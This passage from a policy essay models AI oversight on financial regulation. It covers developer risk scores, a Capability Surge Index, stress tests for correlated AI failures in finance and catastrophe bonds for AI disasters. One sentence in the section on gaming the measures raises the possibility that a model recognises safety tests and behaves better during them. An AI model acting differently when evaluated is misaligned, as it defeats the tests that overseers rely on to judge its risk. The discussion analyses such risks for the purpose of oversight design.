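All three measures apply to one model at a time, so, like the grades that companies receive today, they don't show whether risks are correlated across the sector. Mehta acknowledges the per-model calculation but says that the design covers the sector through standard totals, a search for links between developers, and controls that respond to the totals. The totals show the size of the sector's exposure, but only the comparison of reports and links would show whether that exposure is correlated.

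#### Gaming the measures

Developers would save money by improving their scores without reducing the risk. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions when they model the risk of their own assets. Basel's rule-makers responded with a floor, which stops a bank from using its own model to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's own model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion.

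Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reports. A developer couldn't escape the controls by testing less, because having few red-team hours would lead to tighter controls.

This reply is good for compute at risk, where the main danger is a developer choosing its own scores, but weaker for the robustness score. A developer could train its model on tasks like those in the standard tests, or the model might recognise the tests and behave better during them. If every developer trained for the same tests, their models could also share the weaknesses that the tests missed. Mehta lists shared tests among the links that the coordinator should watch, so the robustness score would add to one of the risks the coordinator is supposed to measure. Secret tests that change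 regularly would reduce this problem but make scores harder to compare over time.

### Buffers that tighten during a surge

Bank supervisors compare lending with the size of the economy to judge whether credit is growing dangerously fast. Mehta proposes a similar measure for AI, the Capability Surge Index, which tracks how quickly total compute at risk is growing among the most important developers. The index also includes AI agents' test scores and counts models that cross thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

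When the index rises, the coordinator must explain publicly whether it will tighten the controls, but tightening is not automatic. Mehta wants controls to relax again when progress slows, partly because rules that only get stricter may not survive a change of government.

The index cannot show why the total is growing. If five developers each score 10 and all rise to 12, the total grows from 50 to 60. It also grows to 60 if one developer's score doubles and the others stay at 10. The first pattern suggests a race or a technique that has spread through the sector, while the second may concern only one company. Mehta accepts this limitation and notes that the measure of lending cannot by itself distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth either. The coordinator could easily publish each developer's contribution beside the total, so that readers could at least tell these two patterns apart.

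#### Whether supervisors can keep up

Credit booms last for years, while AI capabilities can change greatly within months. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. In a year, tasks would become about three times as long at the earlier pace and eight times as long at the later one. An annual review of the reporting rules, the minimum in Mehta's plan, would be far too slow by itself.

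In reply, Mehta proposes that the coordinator measure growth over weeks or a few quarters instead of years. Some events, such as a model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold, would trigger tighter controls at once, even if the index had not risen. There would also be an emergency procedure for changing the reporting rules.

The immediate triggers are the more convincing part because they don't depend on a slow average, though they require developers to test often and report quickly. OpenAI's assessment of Astra in August took only a few days, which suggests that prompt reports are feasible. A coordinator would still need staff who could assess the report and decide on new controls about as quickly, and Mehta offers no evidence that a government body could.

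### Planned exercises and the risk of false assurance

Mehta proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, though the paper reports no experiments. The scenarios include an insider's attempt to steal a developer's internal agent, tampering with the software and data used in training, and a surge in capabilities at several developers. Observers would record how quickly the coordinator assessed each report, how many developers adopted the recommended protection, how long an intruder remained in the system and how useful the disclosures were. Mehta would compare these results with how the same organisations respond today.

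Mehta anticipates the objection that the system could give false assurance. Its measures are estimates built on other estimates, its proposed host agency currently shows little interest in enforcement, and people could take precise-looking ratios as evidence that somebody has the risk under control. The rating agencies' AAA grades had a similar effect on investors before 2008. Mehta replies that the design shares the purpose of the bank rules but not their exact form, and that the pilot exercises would test the measures before anyone relied on them.

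The exercises could show whether the reporting route works. If reports took three weeks to reach the right people, it would clearly have failed. But researchers could learn little from response times about whether a model with a robustness score of 0.62 causes more harm than one with 0.75, or whether 1,000 weighted hours of testing are enough. To find out, they would have to score many models, follow them over time, and check whether the scores predicted incidents and whether developers with more links between them failed together more often. The reporting route is a reasonable candidate for a pilot, but until that research is done, the numerical thresholds are too uncertain to justify relaxing any other protection.

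### Stress tests for correlated AI in finance

Banks and investment firms already have supervisors who can demand data and run stress tests, so a sector-wide test of AI could begin there. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose one for financial markets. It would have four parts:

- **A common shock:** AI systems at many firms receive the same misleading signal at the same time.
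- **A diversity check:** supervisors measure how similar each pair of models is.
- **Second-round effects:** the scenario continues after the first trades move prices, because the new prices influence what the AI systems do next.
- **A capital surcharge:** firms whose models are highly correlated with others' must hold more capital.

A bank that adopts the most popular model may reduce its own errors while making the whole market more fragile, and it has no reason to consider the harm to others. Mehta's measures leave this problem out, but the surcharge would address it by making the bank pay for part of that harm. Supervisors would have to run the diversity check first, because a bank cannot find out by itself how closely its model matches its competitors'.

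#### The monoculture index

Meng and Chen would track the danger with an AI Monoculture Index:

index = adoption × correlation × feedback

Adoption is the share of institutions that rely on AI. Correlation is how much the AI systems' signals have in common. Feedback is how much predictions change what they predict, as when a forecast that a company will fail makes it harder for the company to borrow. The estimates are 0.70 for adoption, 0.60 for correlation and 0.28 for feedback, which give an index of about 0.12.

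In their model, *r* is the index divided by a measure of how strongly trades move prices, and investors' losses in a crisis are multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). They estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, so this effect would raise losses by 18 to 54 per cent.

The index doesn't determine the multiplier by itself, so a supervisor would need to report both. With an index of 0.12, a price measure of 0.8 gives *r* = 0.15 and a multiplier of 1.18, while a price measure of 0.4 gives *r* = 0.30 and a multiplier of 1.43. The index is also zero whenever feedback is zero, even if every institution uses the same faulty model. It therefore suits markets better than layers of safeguards, which can all miss the same dangerous request without feedback between them.

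#### How good the estimates are

Meng and Chen analysed 99.5 million records of American investment managers' holdings from 2013 to 2024. The average similarity between managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The share of their ten largest holdings that managers had in common rose from 38 to 52 per cent.

These figures show that portfolios became more alike, but the role of AI is less certain. Meng and Chen tried to separate AI's effect from other causes, such as the growth of index funds, and describe the result as suggestive. They also inferred the adoption figure of 0.70 from the trend towards similar portfolios, so it is weak evidence that adoption caused the trend. They call feedback the least directly identified of the three numbers, because their method cannot distinguish it from investors learning sensibly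 from prices.

Their policy results are also mixed. They tentatively suggest a limit of 0.5 on correlation for the most important institutions. In their simulated market, this limit brought only a modest improvement, perhaps because correlation started at 0.60. Limiting institutions' reliance on AI instead of human judgement reduced volatility by 26 per cent. Slowing trading made the market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones couldn't replace them. Supervisors could reasonably adopt the scenarios and the diversity check now, since both would produce better data, but the evidence is too weak to set a surcharge or a limit.

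Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, also calls for stress tests in which AI systems fail together at many banks. Kikuchi bases the proposal on the finding that large banks' profits tend to rise when similar banks adopt AI. Kikuchi measured similarity by asset size and had no data on the banks' AI suppliers, so the finding doesn't show that the banks' AI systems would fail together.

### What financial supervisors have run

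In January 2026 a committee of British MPs told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for shocks caused by AI, as Gerace reported in *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say* (2026). Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), agreeing that such tests were valuable. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios and working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents would behave alike, but she gave no results.

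The Bank has since announced or taken part in several exercises. Most concern AI companies' share prices, cyberattacks or computer outages.

| Exercise | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to correlated AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the damage from a fall in AI share prices | Published in July | Covers investors' losses, not errors by AI models |
| Outage at a global cloud provider | Run by an industry group in October | Covers a common cause, but one that stops services instead of corrupting decisions |
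| System-wide test of private markets | Due to finish in 2027 | Includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development |
| Response of financial authorities to simultaneous AI incidents | Scheduled for December | Tests coordination between authorities |
| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | Planned for 2027 | Includes a scenario in which advanced AI disrupts services |
| Simulations of AI trading agents | Under way in April | Directly tests whether AI systems act alike |

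A sharp fall could reduce British economic output by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to the July estimate reported in LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The details of the October, December and 2027 cyber exercises come from Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank had considered AI as the topic of its next system-wide test but had not decided.

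Of the completed exercises, the cloud exercise comes closest to testing for common causes. But an outage is easy to notice because the service stops. If twenty banks' AI systems all misjudged the same borrowers, the banks would keep operating normally and might not find the mistake for months. A useful test would give the banks' systems the same unfamiliar or misleading cases and compare their decisions. Ross and colleagues' simulated market, in which false comments misled every AI trader, shows that researchers can run a small version cheaply.

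No supervisor appears to have published results from such a test on the systems that banks use. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that AI trading could lead to herd-like behaviour, but CNA's report on the warning, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, mentions no stress test of it.

Starting with cyberattacks makes some sense. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. People who make the final decision have a chance to catch a shared error, but that chance will shrink as firms let agents act alone. Supervisors therefore have limited time to measure how alike the systems are before any similarity affects markets.

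The authority also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. This would give finance something like the first step of Mehta's reporting route, but legally binding. If reports named the model and supplier, the authority could look for the same fault at several firms.

Breeden has also discussed how to respond to a shared failure, including the idea that one bank could take over another's basic services during a disruption. This would help only if the two banks did not depend on the same failed system. The Bank is also considering circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash, according to a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext. Meng and Chen's finding about slower trading isn't direct evidence against circuit breakers, because a market-wide halt would stop every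 trader instead of driving out only the fast ones.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Stress tests can reveal a shared weakness, but someone still has to pay for the harm it causes. Ordinary insurers are poorly placed to pay because they have little data on AI disasters, and a single disaster could cost more than an insurer owns. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

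A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a return, called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation.

The proposal estimates an average loss of 2 per cent of the invested money each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would also demand a premium of four to six times that loss, bringing the coupon to 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

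#### The Catastrophic Risk Index

Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent assessment of the developer's safety practices and controls. A safer developer would pay less. The index would draw on work by evaluators such as METR and the AI Security Institute, and developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits.

The incentive would be small at first. According to the proposal, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so a surcharge that formed only part of a $10 million payment would be unlikely to change their plans. The audits might have more effect than the surcharge. Regulators could strengthen the incentive by requiring much more cover, an option included in the proposal.

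The index would also price each developer's practices separately. Two developers with excellent scores could depend on the same contractor or the same type of filter, and neither would pay more for that shared dependence. A disaster that triggered all five developers' bonds at once would leave an average of only $70 million to $100 million of cover for each. To account for correlation, the index would need a surcharge for shared weaknesses, like the one Meng and Chen propose for banks.

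#### When the bond pays

The choice of trigger is a compromise between speed and accuracy. A court judgment would establish who was responsible, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but it might occur without a disaster or fail to occur during one. The proposal would combine the two, so that money would be set aside when the event occurred and a court would release it.

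A bond could also pay out when total losses from AI across the industry passed a set amount. This would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but careless developers would share the cost of their failures with careful ones. According to the proposal, the index would still charge careless developers more. However, this surcharge would initially be small, so it would do little to offset the problem at first.

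Investors would also lose money at a bad time, because an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall. Hurricanes rarely have this effect, which is one reason investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds. The proposal suggests investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This may attract some buyers, but it moves the loss to whoever takes the other side of the bet, so it doesn't reduce the total damage to the market.

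#### What a price could reveal

These bonds could partly supply the market signal that AI safety lacks. The most informative kind would pay out only if two or more developers had a disaster in the same year, though the proposal doesn't include one. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year. Two or more would have one in about 0.4 per cent of years if the disasters were independent, and in 2 per cent if they always happened together, so investors would expect to lose about five times as much in the second case.

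The price of the bonds would reflect what investors believed about correlation, but they would have little evidence for those beliefs. According to the proposal, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't trust the index or didn't understand the trigger. Regulators could interpret the price with more confidence if developers also published the results of joint tests of their safeguards and records of incidents with a common cause.
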